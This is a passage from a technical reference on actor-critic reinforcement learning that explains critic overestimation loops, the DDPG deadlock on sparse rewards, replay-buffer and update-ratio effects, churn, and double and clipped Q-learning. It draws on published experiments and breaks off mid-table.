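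The actor can also supply the critic's targets if it stays near the data. Li and colleagues built an iterative method whose critic evaluates the actor's choices, but each improvement starts again from the behaviour policy and moves only a limited distance, so the policy doesn't drift further away with each step. It scored 400.0 on the same six AntMaze datasets. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) uses a different separation, in which only the first of several actors supplies the critic's targets and the later ones refine the policy.

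Brandfonbrener and colleagues also found an advantage for more steps on halfcheetah-random, where one-step training scored 6.9 and iterative training 16.3. Random actions cover more of the possibilities, and the value of acting randomly afterwards is a poor guide to what a skilled policy could earn. When they mixed in trajectories from the medium dataset, one-step training overtook iterative training at a surprisingly small share of medium data. They suggest coverage and the quality of the behaviour policy as a rough guide to which method will do better, but acknowledge that they have no theory that predicts where the advantage switches.

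The distinction between one-step and iterative methods may also be less sharp than the names suggest. In *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues (2023) studied iterative methods that lower the critic's estimates for the actor's choices and raise them for actions in the data. They proved that, with a penalty coefficient of exactly 1, such a method ends with the same policy as a one-step method that penalises the actor for leaving the data. The proof applies to finite tables of states and actions and to an unusual loss function for the critic. They stress that practical versions of the two methods don't always behave alike, although the theory correctly predicted some of what they observed in CQL. The result doesn't cover methods that penalise only the actor, such as the iterative runs in the table above. It does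 show that, if the penalty on the critic is strong enough, many rounds of improvement need not exploit errors more than one round does.

### How this differs from ordinary overestimation

Double Q-learning addresses the upward bias from taking a maximum over noisy estimates. It uses one estimator to choose the action and another, with different errors, to estimate its value. Brandfonbrener and colleagues consider iterative error exploitation a similar but distinct problem. Offline, successive policies can increasingly exploit the errors of the same finite dataset. The researchers argue that fresh data prevent this in the online setting, for which double Q-learning was designed. They also note that their algorithms alternate between evaluating a policy and improving it, while Q-learning takes a maximum when computing every target.

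The right remedy depends on the cause. In the example with postures A and B, two critics trained on the same misleading data could both credit staying in B with a reward of 2. Taking the lower of their two estimates, as TD3 does, would then change nothing. If the error came from one critic's random starting weights, the second critic would probably give a different estimate, and taking the lower one would help. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used a single critic throughout, so their experiments don't show how much of the bias a second one would have removed.

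If the false reward ε is fixed, no estimate can exceed the highest value of (r + ε)/(1 − γ). In the example that limit is 20, and a third improvement changes neither the policy nor the estimates. A fixed false reward can therefore explain estimates that are far too high and a policy that gets worse, but not divergence, in which the estimates grow without bound.

Growth is unbounded only if ε itself grows, as it does in the self-excitation that Yue and colleagues describe. Their gap u is ε measured at the stored state-action pairs. It keeps growing after the actor's preferred actions have settled, so the growth no longer depends on the actor finding new errors. The two processes can occur one after the other in a single run, as they do in the one-state model.

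An experimenter could distinguish the two mechanisms by tracking the critic's error, ε, at a fixed set of state-action pairs. If ε stays roughly constant at each pair while the actor moves towards pairs where it is high, the actor is exploiting existing errors. If ε rises at pairs that the actor's choices stopped affecting long ago, the critic is amplifying its own errors.

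## Can the pair fail without overestimation?

The actor and critic can also fail without the overestimation that starts the error loop. *The Problem with DDPG* (Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud, 2019) describes a deadlock in which both stop changing, although the policy is poor and the replay buffer contains better actions. The critic can be exactly right when this happens.

### One step to the left

In Matheron and colleagues' simple task, an agent starts at 0 on a line from 0 to 1. Each action moves it by up to 0.1 in either direction. A step that would take the agent below 0 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All other steps earn nothing, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. Any step to the left from the start succeeds, however small.

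With its usual exploration noise, DDPG learned this in only 94 per cent of runs. That noise starts from zero in every episode and builds up gradually, so it hardly disturbs the first step, which matters most here. Matheron and colleagues therefore made one action in ten completely random and added no noise to the rest. This gives the agent at least a 5 per cent chance of earning the reward on the first step of each episode, whatever the actor does. About 1 per cent of 10,000 runs still failed after 100,000 steps. In every failed run, the actor moved right by the full 0.1 from every position.

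A lack of rewards can't explain these failures. After a failed episode of 50 steps, the networks trained on 50 batches of 100 transitions, and about six of those 5,000 transitions had a reward.

Success depended on when the first reward came. In 63 per cent of runs it came within 50 steps, and all of those runs succeeded. The success rate was 96 per cent when the reward came later, and it fell to 87 per cent for runs with no reward in the first 1,600 steps. Part of this pattern may reflect luck at the start. An untrained actor outputs actions close to zero, and if they happen to be slightly negative, it earns the reward almost at once and has little left to learn.

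### The actor moves before there is anything to learn

A late first reward is dangerous because the actor changes even before any reward arrives. Matheron and colleagues removed the reward from the task, so every action was worth exactly 0, and trained both networks on random states and actions. In all ten runs, the actor's output still soon reached one of its limits, 0.1 or −0.1, in every state. This took about as many steps as the early period in which finding the reward makes success most likely.

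An untrained critic's estimates are close to zero but not perfectly flat, and the actor follows any slope in them. With an optimiser such as Adam, even a tiny slope can move the actor quickly. The largest estimate also grew for a while, although there was no reward to learn from.

At this stage, the actor is therefore following only the critic's error, as it does in the error loop. But here the error soon stops growing, and the critic settles while the actor stays at its limit. Matheron and colleagues say that overestimation plays no key role in the failure. This is true of the deadlock itself, which can persist without any error, but the critic's early errors help bring the actor there.

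### Why a correct critic gives no direction

Suppose the actor has drifted to the right-hand limit and the critic has learned the value of that policy:

π(s) = 0.1

Q(s, a) = 1 if s + a < 0, and 0 otherwise

These are the true action-values, because a step below 0 earns 1, and after any other step the agent walks right and earns nothing. Matheron and colleagues prove that neither network's update changes this pair.

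The critic's training error is zero on every possible batch. If a step goes below 0, the episode ends and the target is 1, which matches the critic's estimate. Otherwise, the target is 0 + γQ(s′, 0.1). Since s′ is never negative, s′ + 0.1 is above 0, so Q(s′, 0.1) is 0 and the target is 0, which also matches the estimate.

The actor follows the slope of the critic's estimate at a = 0.1. That slope is zero because a slightly smaller step to the right is also worth 0, so the actor stays where it is. The proof assumes a critic that can represent the values exactly and leaves out target networks.

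The reward can't spread to earlier states either. Suppose the buffer holds a step from 0.15 to 0.05. One more step to the left would earn the reward, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the first step could be worth 0.99. But DDPG computes its target from the actor's next action, which is a step to the right, so the target is 0. Q-learning would use the highest estimate at 0.05, which is 1, so its target would be 0.99. DDPG's critic has learned that stepping left from 0.05 earns the reward, but neither the actor's update nor the critic's uses that estimate.

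The argument holds for any batch, so better data should not help. Matheron and colleagues tested this by letting the optimal policy choose the agent's actions after 20,000 steps, while the actor and critic continued training. Every new episode then ended in a reward on its first step, but the stuck runs did not recover. This is the strongest evidence for the deadlock because it comes from real networks rather than the idealised critic in the proof.

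The flat values aren't peculiar to this line. In a deterministic task where only the last step of an episode can earn a reward,

Q^π(s, a) = γᴺr

where N is the number of further steps the policy needs to reach a reward of size r. If it never reaches one, the value is 0. A small change in the action usually leaves N and r as they were, so the values form plateaus (1, 0.99, 0.9801 and so on for a reward of 1) with sudden jumps between them. Matheron and colleagues prove that the slope is zero wherever it exists. The delicate case is close to zero, where infinitely many plateaus lie close together. But with one reward size and γ = 0.99, neighbouring positive values always differ by 1 per cent, which is too coarse a staircase for a steady slope.

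An actor that reaches the goal slowly is also on a plateau, so the same flatness can stop a mediocre policy from improving. The outcome depends on how good the policy was when the critic's estimates came to match the policy's returns.

### Why most runs escape

The actor drifted to the right in about half of all runs, but only about 1 per cent failed. Matheron and colleagues attribute the low failure rate to the critic's imperfect approximation. A neural network can't reproduce a vertical jump in value, so it usually fits a slope between the worthless actions and the rewarded ones, and the actor can follow that slope back to the left. The critic may also converge slowly enough for the actor to escape before the value estimates flatten.

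Training flattens the ramp, because the critic also learns from the many actions that are worth 0. In a failed run, a magnified plot of the critic's estimates showed small bumps where the true values are flat. The estimates had a local peak at a = 0.1 and dipped between there and the rewarded actions. The network had overshot while fitting the jump, and the resulting slope kept the actor at 0.1. The real failures therefore differ slightly from the fixed point in the proof. Approximation error helped most of the runs that drifted to the right to recover, but it also helped to keep a few of them stuck.

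### Two failures that call for opposite speeds

| | Error loop | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's estimate for the actor's choice | Rises above the true value | Close to the true value of a poor policy |
| Slope at the actor's action | Leads to overrated actions | Zero, or leads back to the same poor action |
| Better data | Can expose the overestimate | Did not free stuck runs in the one-dimensional task |
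| Network that changes too fast | Actor | Critic |

Matheron and colleagues describe DDPG as lying between two extremes. If the actor learns much faster than the critic, it always outputs roughly the action with the highest estimated value, and DDPG behaves like Q-learning. If the critic learns much faster, it converges to the value of the current policy before that policy changes. The deadlock arises near the second extreme. In the one-state model earlier in this reference, errors kept growing when the actor was fast and died out when it was slow.

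Slowing the actor should therefore help with the error loop. In the sparse-reward task, however, a slower actor gives the critic time to flatten the ramp that the actor needs, but it should also make the deadlock less likely because the actor drifts less before the first reward. Matheron and colleagues don't report runs with different learning rates, so it isn't known which effect is larger. They expect TD3 to be vulnerable too, because it updates the actor as DDPG does and still computes its targets at the actor's next action. TD3 also takes the lower of two critics' estimates, but this can't help when both are correct.

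Matheron and colleagues tried a variant of DDPG called DDPG-argmax, which draws 100 random actions and trains the actor to output the one with the highest estimate. The success rate on the one-dimensional task quickly reached 100 per cent. Only the actor's update had changed, which is good evidence that the actor had been stuck because it followed the local slope. But speeding up the actor in this way has the opposite risk, because it can jump straight to the critic's worst overestimate. Few such errors remain in a task with one action dimension and plenty of random data, but there would be far more opportunities for them when controlling a robot with many joints.

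An experimenter could use the same search to tell the two failures apart in a collapsed run. They would take some saved states, find the action that the critic rates highest in each, run it in the simulator, and let the actor choose every action after that. If these actions earn much more than the actor's own choices, the critic is right and the actor is stuck. If they earn no more, the critic is overrating them. The saved states must include some that are one step from a reward because, as the example above shows, a deadlocked critic recognises only the last step of a good route.

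### Does it happen in larger tasks?

The proof needs a deterministic task and sparse rewards, and either condition can fail. Suppose a random push of up to 0.2 in either direction followed every step on the line. From 0, a step of 0.1 to the right would then end below 0 in 25 per cent of cases, and a step of 0.05 in 37.5 per cent. The true values would rise to the left, and the actor could follow that slope. A small bonus for being close to 0 would also create a slope.

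Matheron and colleagues looked for the deadlock in a version of HalfCheetah that gives 2 points for every step on which the robot runs faster than a set speed, and none otherwise. Over six seeds, DDPG-argmax outperformed DDPG. They then let a pre-trained policy, whose episodes scored above 1,950 out of a possible 2,000, take over for one episode in 20. DDPG improved a lot but still didn't solve the task, while DDPG-argmax performed as before.

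Matheron and colleagues conclude that the actor's update is DDPG's main weakness, but the result is less clear than that. Good data made a large difference in this task but none to the stuck runs on the line, so at least part of DDPG's trouble here was missing experience. DDPG also found rewards on its own. When rewards don't end the episode, the proof applies only if the actor earns no reward in any state, so it doesn't cover a robot that already runs fast enough some of the time. Matheron and colleagues also say that in larger tasks it is hard to separate the deadlock from overestimation and other failures.

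Mazes raise the same difficulty. In *PBCS*, Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2020) found that DDPG and TD3 could steer a point to its target only in the simplest two-dimensional mazes. DDPG still failed in mazes larger than 2 × 2 when a search algorithm first supplied a successful route and DDPG trained on longer and longer stretches of it. But this training added a reward for getting closer to the target, so there was no reason to expect a flat critic. A lower discount factor helped in the smaller mazes. *PBCS* offers an explanation that involves overestimation, in which the critic wrongly extends high values through walls and a discount factor close to 1 slows the correction.

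An early reward can be crucial for another reason. *GEP-PG* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) studies a car that must build up momentum to climb a hill. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, and each step carries a small penalty for acceleration. DDPG reached the goal within 50,000 steps in 22 per cent of trials with noise on the actions, and in 42 per cent with noise on the actor's weights. A search that ignored the rewards needed fewer than 4,000 steps on average to reach it. Until the car first reaches the goal, standing still is the best policy in the data, and a critic that learns this correctly pushes the actor towards stopping. The critic's slope here points the wrong way rather than being zero, again without any overestimation.

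*AFU* (Perrin-Gilbert, 2024) gives the cleanest example of an actor that fails with an accurate critic. The actor is SAC's, which solved the earlier one-dimensional task at once. It widens its distribution of actions where the critic is flat, so it can move off a plateau. The new task has one state, and every episode lasts one step. An action a between −0.6 and 1 earns 5 − 100(a − 0.1)², and any action below −0.6 earns 0. The best action is 0.1, but the reward just to the right of −0.6 is about −44. While SAC's actions were still widely spread, the heavy losses pushed them below −0.6. Once they had narrowed, the drop in reward at −0.6 kept them there, although the critic matched the true rewards almost perfectly. One-step episodes involve no bootstrapping, so the error loop can't operate.

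Two later papers report related problems in harder control tasks. Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, observe that DDPG and TD3 actors tend to get stuck at local peaks of the critic in tasks such as handling objects with a robotic hand. Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, replaced the smooth rewards of seven standard tasks with stepped ones. They trained an actor on the critic's estimates for many nearby actions instead of on the slope at one action. It had a higher average score than DDPG on six of the tasks, though some of the gains were small compared with the spread between the five seeds. On Humanoid, the largest robot, it averaged 144, compared with 580 for DDPG. In their one-state example, DDPG's critic was also jagged, which is a different problem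 from a correct critic with no slope.

Perrin-Gilbert suggests that deadlocks may be rare on the usual benchmarks, after comparing two versions of a new algorithm. The actor in one version gets caught at the cliff, as SAC's does, while the actor in the other escapes. The two versions performed about equally well across seven MuJoCo tasks with their ordinary, dense rewards.

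## Does new experience correct the errors?

Better data couldn't help the deadlocked runs, because the critic's estimates were already accurate for a poor policy. In the error loop, the estimates are wrong, and an online agent's own actions should expose the mistake. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, give the usual argument. If the critic overrates an unfamiliar action, the actor chooses it, the outcome enters the data, and the estimate comes down. They add that the error may even help by leading the agent to explore. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same feedback and note that only exploration can correct underestimates.

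The correction also depends on the critic's other estimates. In the Hopper example, the critic values a thigh torque of 0.8 at 160, but its true value is 140. Once the robot has tried that torque, the buffer holds the true reward and next posture, but the training target still includes the critic's estimate for that posture. If that estimate is right, the target is 140. If the critic overrates the actor's next choice by 20, the target is 159.8, and the new record barely changes the critic's value for the torque. The target contains no estimate only when the robot falls, so the correction may have to start at the fall and move back one step at a time. *DisCor* (2020) tries to reduce this problem by giving less weight to transitions whose targets are probably wrong.

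Training also samples each new record rarely when the buffer holds many old ones. With a full buffer of a million entries and batches of 64, it draws any particular record once every 15,625 updates on average, compared with once every 156 for a buffer of 10,000. The robot will repeat a bad torque in many hops, so similar records accumulate, but at first the older data far outnumber them.

### How long old data can delay the correction

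In the one-state model from earlier, with the actor at a = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the critic's weight w changes at a rate proportional to (0.8 − 1.2p)w, where p is the share of training samples that record a = 1. The error therefore shrinks only when more than two thirds of the samples record that action.

Suppose the buffer starts out full, with N records of a = 0. At every step the agent tries a = 1, adds the result and discards the oldest record. The actor stays where it is, because the critic's slope is positive as long as w is. After t steps, p = t/N. With a critic learning rate of η and G updates per step, w has by then grown by a factor of

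exp[ ηG(0.8t − 0.6t²/N) ]

until the last old record goes at t = N. The error peaks after two thirds of N steps, and it is back at its starting size after 1.5N. For η = 0.001 this gives:

| Buffer size | Updates per step | Error at its peak, relative to the start | Steps until it is back at its starting size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.3 times | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 8.4 times | 1,500 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 14 times | 15,000 |
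| 10,000 | 8 | 1.8 billion times | 15,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 380 billion times | 150,000 |

In every row the agent tries the overrated action at each step and records the true outcome. The error eventually disappears, but it can grow enormously first. Extra updates don't make it start shrinking sooner, because that depends only on how fast new records replace old ones. They only amplify the error further before then. With a discount factor of 0.99, recovery takes 12.75 buffer lengths instead of 1.5, because even a buffer full of correct records for a = 1 reduces the error only slowly.

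The model probably exaggerates the danger for a real critic, which has many weights and usually a target network to slow the growth.

### Two DDPG agents with the same data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested what happens when a DDPG agent never tries its own actions. In their most informative experiment, they trained two DDPG agents with different random initial weights side by side on Hopper for a million steps. Both agents learned from the same replay buffer, but only one collected the data, adding a little noise to its actions.

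The second agent did much worse in all five trials, though the paper shows the returns only as curves. Its value estimates diverged, while those of the agent that collected the data stayed stable. Both agents had the same data, so the gap came from the data suiting only the actor that collected it, rather than from a general shortage.

In two variations, the second agent trained on a fixed dataset of a million transitions. The first dataset covered a wide range of states and actions because it came from the whole training run of an agent that explored with much larger noise. The second agent's estimates were still highly unstable. The other dataset came from a trained expert. The second agent soon chose actions that the expert never took, its estimates rapidly diverged, and it failed to learn.

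Fujimoto and colleagues call the underlying problem extrapolation error, meaning that the critic gives unrealistic values to state-action pairs missing from the data. It results from distribution shift, and they list three contributing causes:

- The data contain nothing close to the actor's choice, so the estimate for it can be arbitrarily bad.
- In an environment with randomness, a few stored outcomes of an action may misrepresent the real probabilities.
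- Training weights each error by how often the state-action pair occurs in the data, so the critic may fit common pairs well and the actor's preferred pairs badly.

Extrapolation error can go in either direction, but the error loop turns it into persistent overestimation.

An agent needs less data on a smaller task. Fujimoto and colleagues found that DDPG learned successfully on a pendulum and a two-jointed arm from only 5,000 steps of random actions. Those tasks have one or two torques to choose, so random actions soon cover most of the possibilities. Hopper has three torques and many more postures, and a million varied steps weren't enough for DDPG to learn it.

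The side-by-side experiment is good evidence that acting on its own choices keeps a DDPG agent from diverging. The critic can still be inaccurate, since measurements in the paper that introduced TD3 show clear overestimation in ordinary online DDPG on the same task. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the second agent's actor, because that actor kept learning throughout.

### How much of its own data does an agent need?

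Ostrovski and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Atari games with Double DQN, which has no separate actor. The agent picks the joystick move with the highest estimated value. An active agent learned from its own play, while a passive agent with different starting weights trained on the same batches in the same order. The passive agent generally failed to learn well, and after 100 million steps the two agents gave different moves the highest estimate in more than three quarters of states on average.

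In a further experiment, the passive agent also played, and its own experience was mixed into its training batches. The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20 per cent of the data was its own, and disappeared at half. The one-state model requires a larger share than that. However, this result comes from only four games, all played with joystick moves.

The experiment also showed that an agent can play poorly without runaway estimates. When the passive agent used the active agent's choices and estimates in its targets, it no longer overestimated values relative to the active agent, but it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. So bootstrapping amplified the errors but was not the main cause of the failure. Small errors in ranking rarely tried moves were enough to cause it, because an agent that always picks the top-rated move will act on them.

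In another version, the passive agent started as an exact copy of a trained agent. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the resulting data. The copy's performance collapsed rapidly in all but the easiest games, even though the data came from the policy it had started with. It also collapsed when it trained on complete observed returns, without bootstrapping. The copy's estimates were accurate for the moves in the data but sometimes far too high for moves the original rarely made. In online training, the agent would have tried those moves and learned from the results.

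A larger buffer helped the passive agent somewhat, although it mostly postponed the failure. In the one-state model, a larger buffer makes the error worse because it dilutes new corrections. The passive agent adds no experience of its own, so it has no corrections to dilute, and it benefits because data from more policies cover more of the alternatives. For an agent that does act, a larger buffer covers more actions but also delays the influence of new evidence. More updates on the same data made the passive agent worse, which suggests that training longer between new steps could harm an online agent too.

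### Many updates for each new step

The update-to-data ratio is the number of gradient updates for each new step of experience. DDPG and its close relatives normally use a ratio of 1. New steps on a real robot are slow and expensive, so researchers want to learn more from each one. *R2R2* (2026) describes ratios of about 20 as a recent trend.

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) studied an extreme case. They collected 1,000 random transitions in a simple task, in which a robotic finger spins an object, and trained a SAC agent on them for 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates before letting it act again. The critic's estimates for those transitions grew far too large. Rewards in this task lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so no true value can exceed 100. Earlier work had suggested that such an agent overfits its first experiences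 and never recovers, but in that case the critic should at least have been accurate on the transitions it had trained on.

New experience corrected many of these critics, but slowly. The more updates an agent had made before acting again, the longer it took to start learning. In some runs the critic's estimates had to come down before the agent could learn. In others the estimates dropped suddenly and the critic's internal features collapsed into a few dimensions, after which the agent did not always recover.

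Hussing and colleagues made several changes that help separate the actor's part in the divergence from the critic's. Adding a term that kept the actor close to the stored actions made the divergence much smaller but didn't remove it, so the actor's unfamiliar choices contributed a great deal. The divergence almost vanished when the researchers replaced Adam with plain gradient descent with momentum. It was even larger with RMSProp, which keeps Adam's rescaling of the updates but drops its momentum. These runs used a smoother type of network unit. With the standard type, plain gradient descent made the actor diverge instead. They attribute the start of the growth to overrated, unfamiliar actions and its acceleration to the optimiser. Freezing the actor would have been a cleaner test, because an actor held near the data can still move a little towards whatever the critic overrates.

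The critic's estimates can also diverge while new data keep arriving. In five SAC runs on a humanoid running task with 32 updates per step, they diverged at arbitrary times, not only at the beginning. Neither the new data nor SAC's precaution of using the lower of two critics' estimates prevented this.

When Hussing and colleagues rescaled the critic's internal features to a fixed length, the divergence in the finger task stopped, and agents learned much better at high ratios. But performance across 15 tasks was still slightly worse with 32 updates per step than with 8. Periodically resetting only the actor to fresh weights recovered a meaningful part of that loss, so something was going wrong in the actor even when the critic's estimates no longer diverged. The researchers say they know of no work that has investigated what it is.

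### New actions in old states

An agent's new experience comes from the states its current actor visits, but the critic's targets use the action that actor would choose in every stored next state, including states only earlier actors reached. Suppose an early Hopper policy often leaned far back and the current one never does. The buffer still contains transitions that end in that posture, and their targets depend on the critic's value for the torque the current actor would choose there. Because the robot no longer reaches that posture, it never tries that torque there, and new experience can't directly correct the critic's estimate.

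Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024), in *MAD-TD*, measured this problem on a simulated dog that has to walk, one of the hardest tasks in the DeepMind Control suite. They trained TD3 with a network design meant to prevent divergence and set aside 5 per cent of transitions as validation data. They also reset the simulator to each saved state, took the current actor's action, and checked the critic against the real outcome. The critic's error was lowest on its training data, higher on the validation data, and higher again on the current actor's actions. Ordinary overfitting would explain the difference between training and validation data, but not the further increase.

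Overestimation also grew as the researchers raised the number of updates per step from 1 to 8 and 16. The estimates didn't diverge completely, which they attribute to the steady supply of new data, but severe overestimation early in training took a long time to fade.

For a linear critic, Voelcker and colleagues show where the instability comes from. Training is stable if a certain matrix is positive definite, and the matrix splits into two parts:

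Σ Dᵢ(I − γPΠ) = Σ Dᵢ(I − γPΠᵢ) + γ Σ DᵢP(Πᵢ − Π)

Π stands for the current policy, the Πᵢ for the earlier policies that filled the buffer, Dᵢ for how often each of them visited each state-action pair, and P for the transition probabilities. The part with I − γPΠᵢ describes what would happen if the critic evaluated each old policy on that policy's own data, which is stable. The part with Πᵢ − Π can cancel this stability, and it is guaranteed to disappear only when the policies are the same. In the one-state model with γ = 0.9, the error shrinks at a rate proportional to

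(0.1 + 0.3p) − 0.9(1 − p)

The difference between old and new actions contributes the −0.9(1 − p), which outweighs the rest until p reaches two thirds.

To supply the missing actions, the researchers trained a separate network to predict the next state and reward. In each batch they replaced 5 per cent of the real transitions with predicted ones that started from the same stored states but used the current actor's actions. The critic's error for those actions fell to about the level of its validation error, and the early overestimation disappeared. On the dog tasks, more updates per step had previously left performance unchanged or made it worse, but with the predicted transitions performance improved or stayed the same.

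When the predicted transitions used random actions instead of the actor's, performance fell almost to its level without predicted transitions. The amount of extra data was the same, so the benefit came from showing the critic the outcomes of the actions that enter its targets. Only 5 per cent is enough here, whereas the one-state model needs more than two thirds. This critic has many more weights than that model, and it also sees the current actor's action in the old states themselves, which ordinary new experience may never provide.

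Voelcker and colleagues describe the actor's updates as a nearly adversarial search for overrated actions. As evidence, they searched for the small changes to the actor's action that most changed the critic's estimate. On three humanoid tasks, these changes had a larger effect on critics trained without predicted transitions than on critics trained with them, for at least part of training. A critic whose estimates vary sharply between similar actions gives the actor more overrated actions to find. But the actor kept learning in all these runs, and raising the update ratio made updates to both networks more frequent, so the experiments don't show how much of the extra overestimation would have developed with a fixed actor.

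### Corrections that later updates undo

A correction may also fail to last. Suppose a batch includes the record of the robot's stumble, and training lowers the estimate for a torque of 0.8 from 160 to 158. The next few thousand batches probably won't contain that record, but each one changes weights that the estimate depends on. The estimate could be back at 160 before training draws the record again.

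Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, study these side effects, which they call churn. Value churn is the change that an update causes in the critic's estimates for state-action pairs outside the batch. Policy churn is the corresponding change in the actor's outputs. If an update changes the critic's weights from θ to θ′ and the actor's from φ to φ′, then for a state s and action a that weren't in the batch,

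value churn = Q_θ′(s, a) − Q_θ(s, a)

policy churn = π_φ′(s) − π_φ(s)

To a first approximation, value churn is the neural tangent kernel between the two inputs multiplied by the critic's error on the batch. It is therefore the same side effect that drives self-excitation, measured at any state rather than only at the next one.

The two kinds of churn affect each other. Value churn can change the critic's slope in states outside the batch, which changes the direction of the actor's later updates. Policy churn changes the actor's choices in those states, which changes the critic's later targets. Tang and Berseth derive the resulting bias for two consecutive updates and argue that it can accumulate over many. This resembles the error loop, except that an accidental change in either direction can start it, not only overestimation.

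One of the few studies to treat the actor and critic separately tested a penalty on churn, the change in a network's outputs on data outside the batch it is training on. In TD3 and SAC, the study applied the penalty to either the critic or the actor, using a separate batch to measure churn. Each version reduced churn in its own network. Reducing the actor's churn often improved returns, most clearly on Ant, while reducing the critic's churn helped only slightly. The study suggests that the critic's target network already limits the effect of the critic's churn, and that the actor's churn matters more because the actor directly controls what the agent does.

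A steadier actor can evidently help even without a loop between actor and critic, so this result doesn't prove that the actor drives the loop. In implicit Q-learning, the critic never uses the actor's choices, so no such loop can exist. Yet when Tang and Berseth reduced policy churn there, the average score rose on five of six AntMaze datasets, for example from 77.0 to 84.4 on the simplest maze. In TD3 and SAC, they compare churn and returns but not the critics' errors, so the size of any effect on overestimation remains unknown.

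### Update ratios and recent data since 2025

Later work treats a high update ratio as workable, depending on other settings. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) notes that raising the ratio alone can worsen performance, and studies it together with the learning rate and batch size. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) finds that higher ratios call for smaller batches. In small networks, large batches led to ordinary overfitting, reducing the critic's error on training data but increasing it on validation data. Larger networks were less prone to this. Validation data come from the same mixture of policies as the training data, so this measurement would not capture the extra error that Voelcker and colleagues found for the current actor's actions.

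*Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (2026) comes closer to separating the two networks' effects, because it varies the actor's and the critic's update ratios independently. More actor updates per step helped actors that used a beta distribution, which is confined to a fixed range, but destabilised those that used a Gaussian. With a fast-learning critic, raising the Gaussian actor's learning rate caused a much stronger collapse than giving it more updates. The paper attributes the instability to both networks changing fast at once, not to the actor's movement alone. This fits the error loop, although a collapse in returns doesn't show whether the critic was overestimating.

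There is less evidence on training the critic only with recent data, but in theory it involves a trade-off. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) splits the critic's error into one term that shrinks with varied data and another that shrinks when the data cover the current policy, which can favour recent experience. *Policy as Data* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for training the actor. A short history reduces distribution shift but makes the estimates noisier, while a long one pulls them towards older policies.

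Only one of these papers, *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), directly compares training a critic on the newest data alone with training it on a buffer that also holds older data. It uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a mostly on-policy method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The better choice depended on the task and the settings, and on a simple reaching task the older data brought only a negligible gain. Unlike DDPG's actor, PPO's doesn't follow the slope of the critic with respect to the action, so the critic's overestimate of an action can't draw the actor toward it in the same way. The result is therefore little evidence of whether a shorter buffer would weaken the error loop.

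Recent data need not replace all the old data. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) combines a small buffer of recent steps with a selection of representative older ones, and in a simulated pinball task this performed about as well as a conventional buffer 50 times larger. In *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (2025), the robot's own experience makes up at most half of every batch, because the other half comes from a frozen set of demonstrations. In the one-state model, an error would keep growing at that share. The robot's critic uses normalisation to prevent severe overestimation, which the paper calls crucial to performance, and the policy starts from an imitation of the demonstrations, so its actions are less likely to be far from the old data.

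## Which changes to training weaken the loop?

New experience can correct a critic's errors, but sometimes slowly, and offline training collects none. Researchers have therefore also changed how the actor and critic are updated. Some methods make the critic's targets less prone to overestimation, others limit how fast or how far the actor can change, and a few compute the targets without some or all of the actors.

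### A second opinion on the actor's choice

The actor chooses actions using almost the same value estimates that go into the critic's targets, and the error loop depends on this overlap. Computing the targets with a second critic whose errors are unrelated to the first's would break the link.

Double DQN uses the target network as the second critic. In actor-critic form, its target is

y = r + γQ′(s′, π(s′))

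This barely reduces overestimation, as the earlier measurements on Hopper and Walker2d showed. Fujimoto and colleagues say the two critics stay too similar because the actor changes slowly. The copy catches up with most changes in the critic within a few hundred updates, but an actor may spend thousands of updates moving towards an overrated torque. If the current critic overrates the torque by 20, its copy probably overrates it by nearly as much.

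Double Q-learning, an older method, trains two critics with different starting weights. The actor-critic version has two actors as well. Each actor follows its own critic, but the other critic evaluates its choice:

y₁ = r + γQ₂′(s′, π₁(s′))

y₂ = r + γQ₁′(s′, π₂(s′))

On the same two tasks, this reduced overestimation more than Double DQN did but did not eliminate it, because the critics still share a replay buffer and each helps compute the other's targets.

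### Taking the lower estimate

TD3 uses a variant called clipped double Q-learning. It has a single actor, which follows the first critic, and both critics train on the same target:

y = r + γ min(Q₁′(s′, π′(s′)), Q₂′(s′, π′(s′)))

Suppose the first critic estimates a torque's value at 160 when the true value is 140. If the second critic's estimate is 145, the target uses 145, which reduces the error from 20 to 5. If the second estimate is 170, Double Q-learning would use it and make the error worse, but taking the minimum keeps the estimate at 160. The target can therefore never be higher than the one the first critic would have produced alone.

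The one-state model from earlier shows how taking the minimum of two critics' estimates can fail. If we add a second critic with its own weight, w₂, and train both critics on the lower estimate, the shared target pulls both weights towards itself at the same rate. The difference between the weights therefore shrinks by 63 per cent in every unit of time. After five units, less than 1 per cent of it is left, so taking the lower estimate has almost no effect.

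The outcome then depends on what happens before the critics agree. Suppose the first critic's weight starts at 0.1, the actor and critics have equal learning rates, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the second critic's weight starts at −0.1, the action only reaches about 0.03 before the first critic's slope reverses, and both errors die out. If it starts at 0.05, both critics overrate the same actions and the estimates diverge. Real networks are more flexible, so two critics can agree on every stored action and still differ on unfamiliar ones because their starting weights differ. Taking the minimum of their estimates can help with those unfamiliar actions.

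Fujimoto and colleagues tested the minimum by removing it from TD3 and by replacing it with each of the older methods. They also removed TD3's other two changes, one at a time. The scores are averages over the last ten evaluations of ten runs.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
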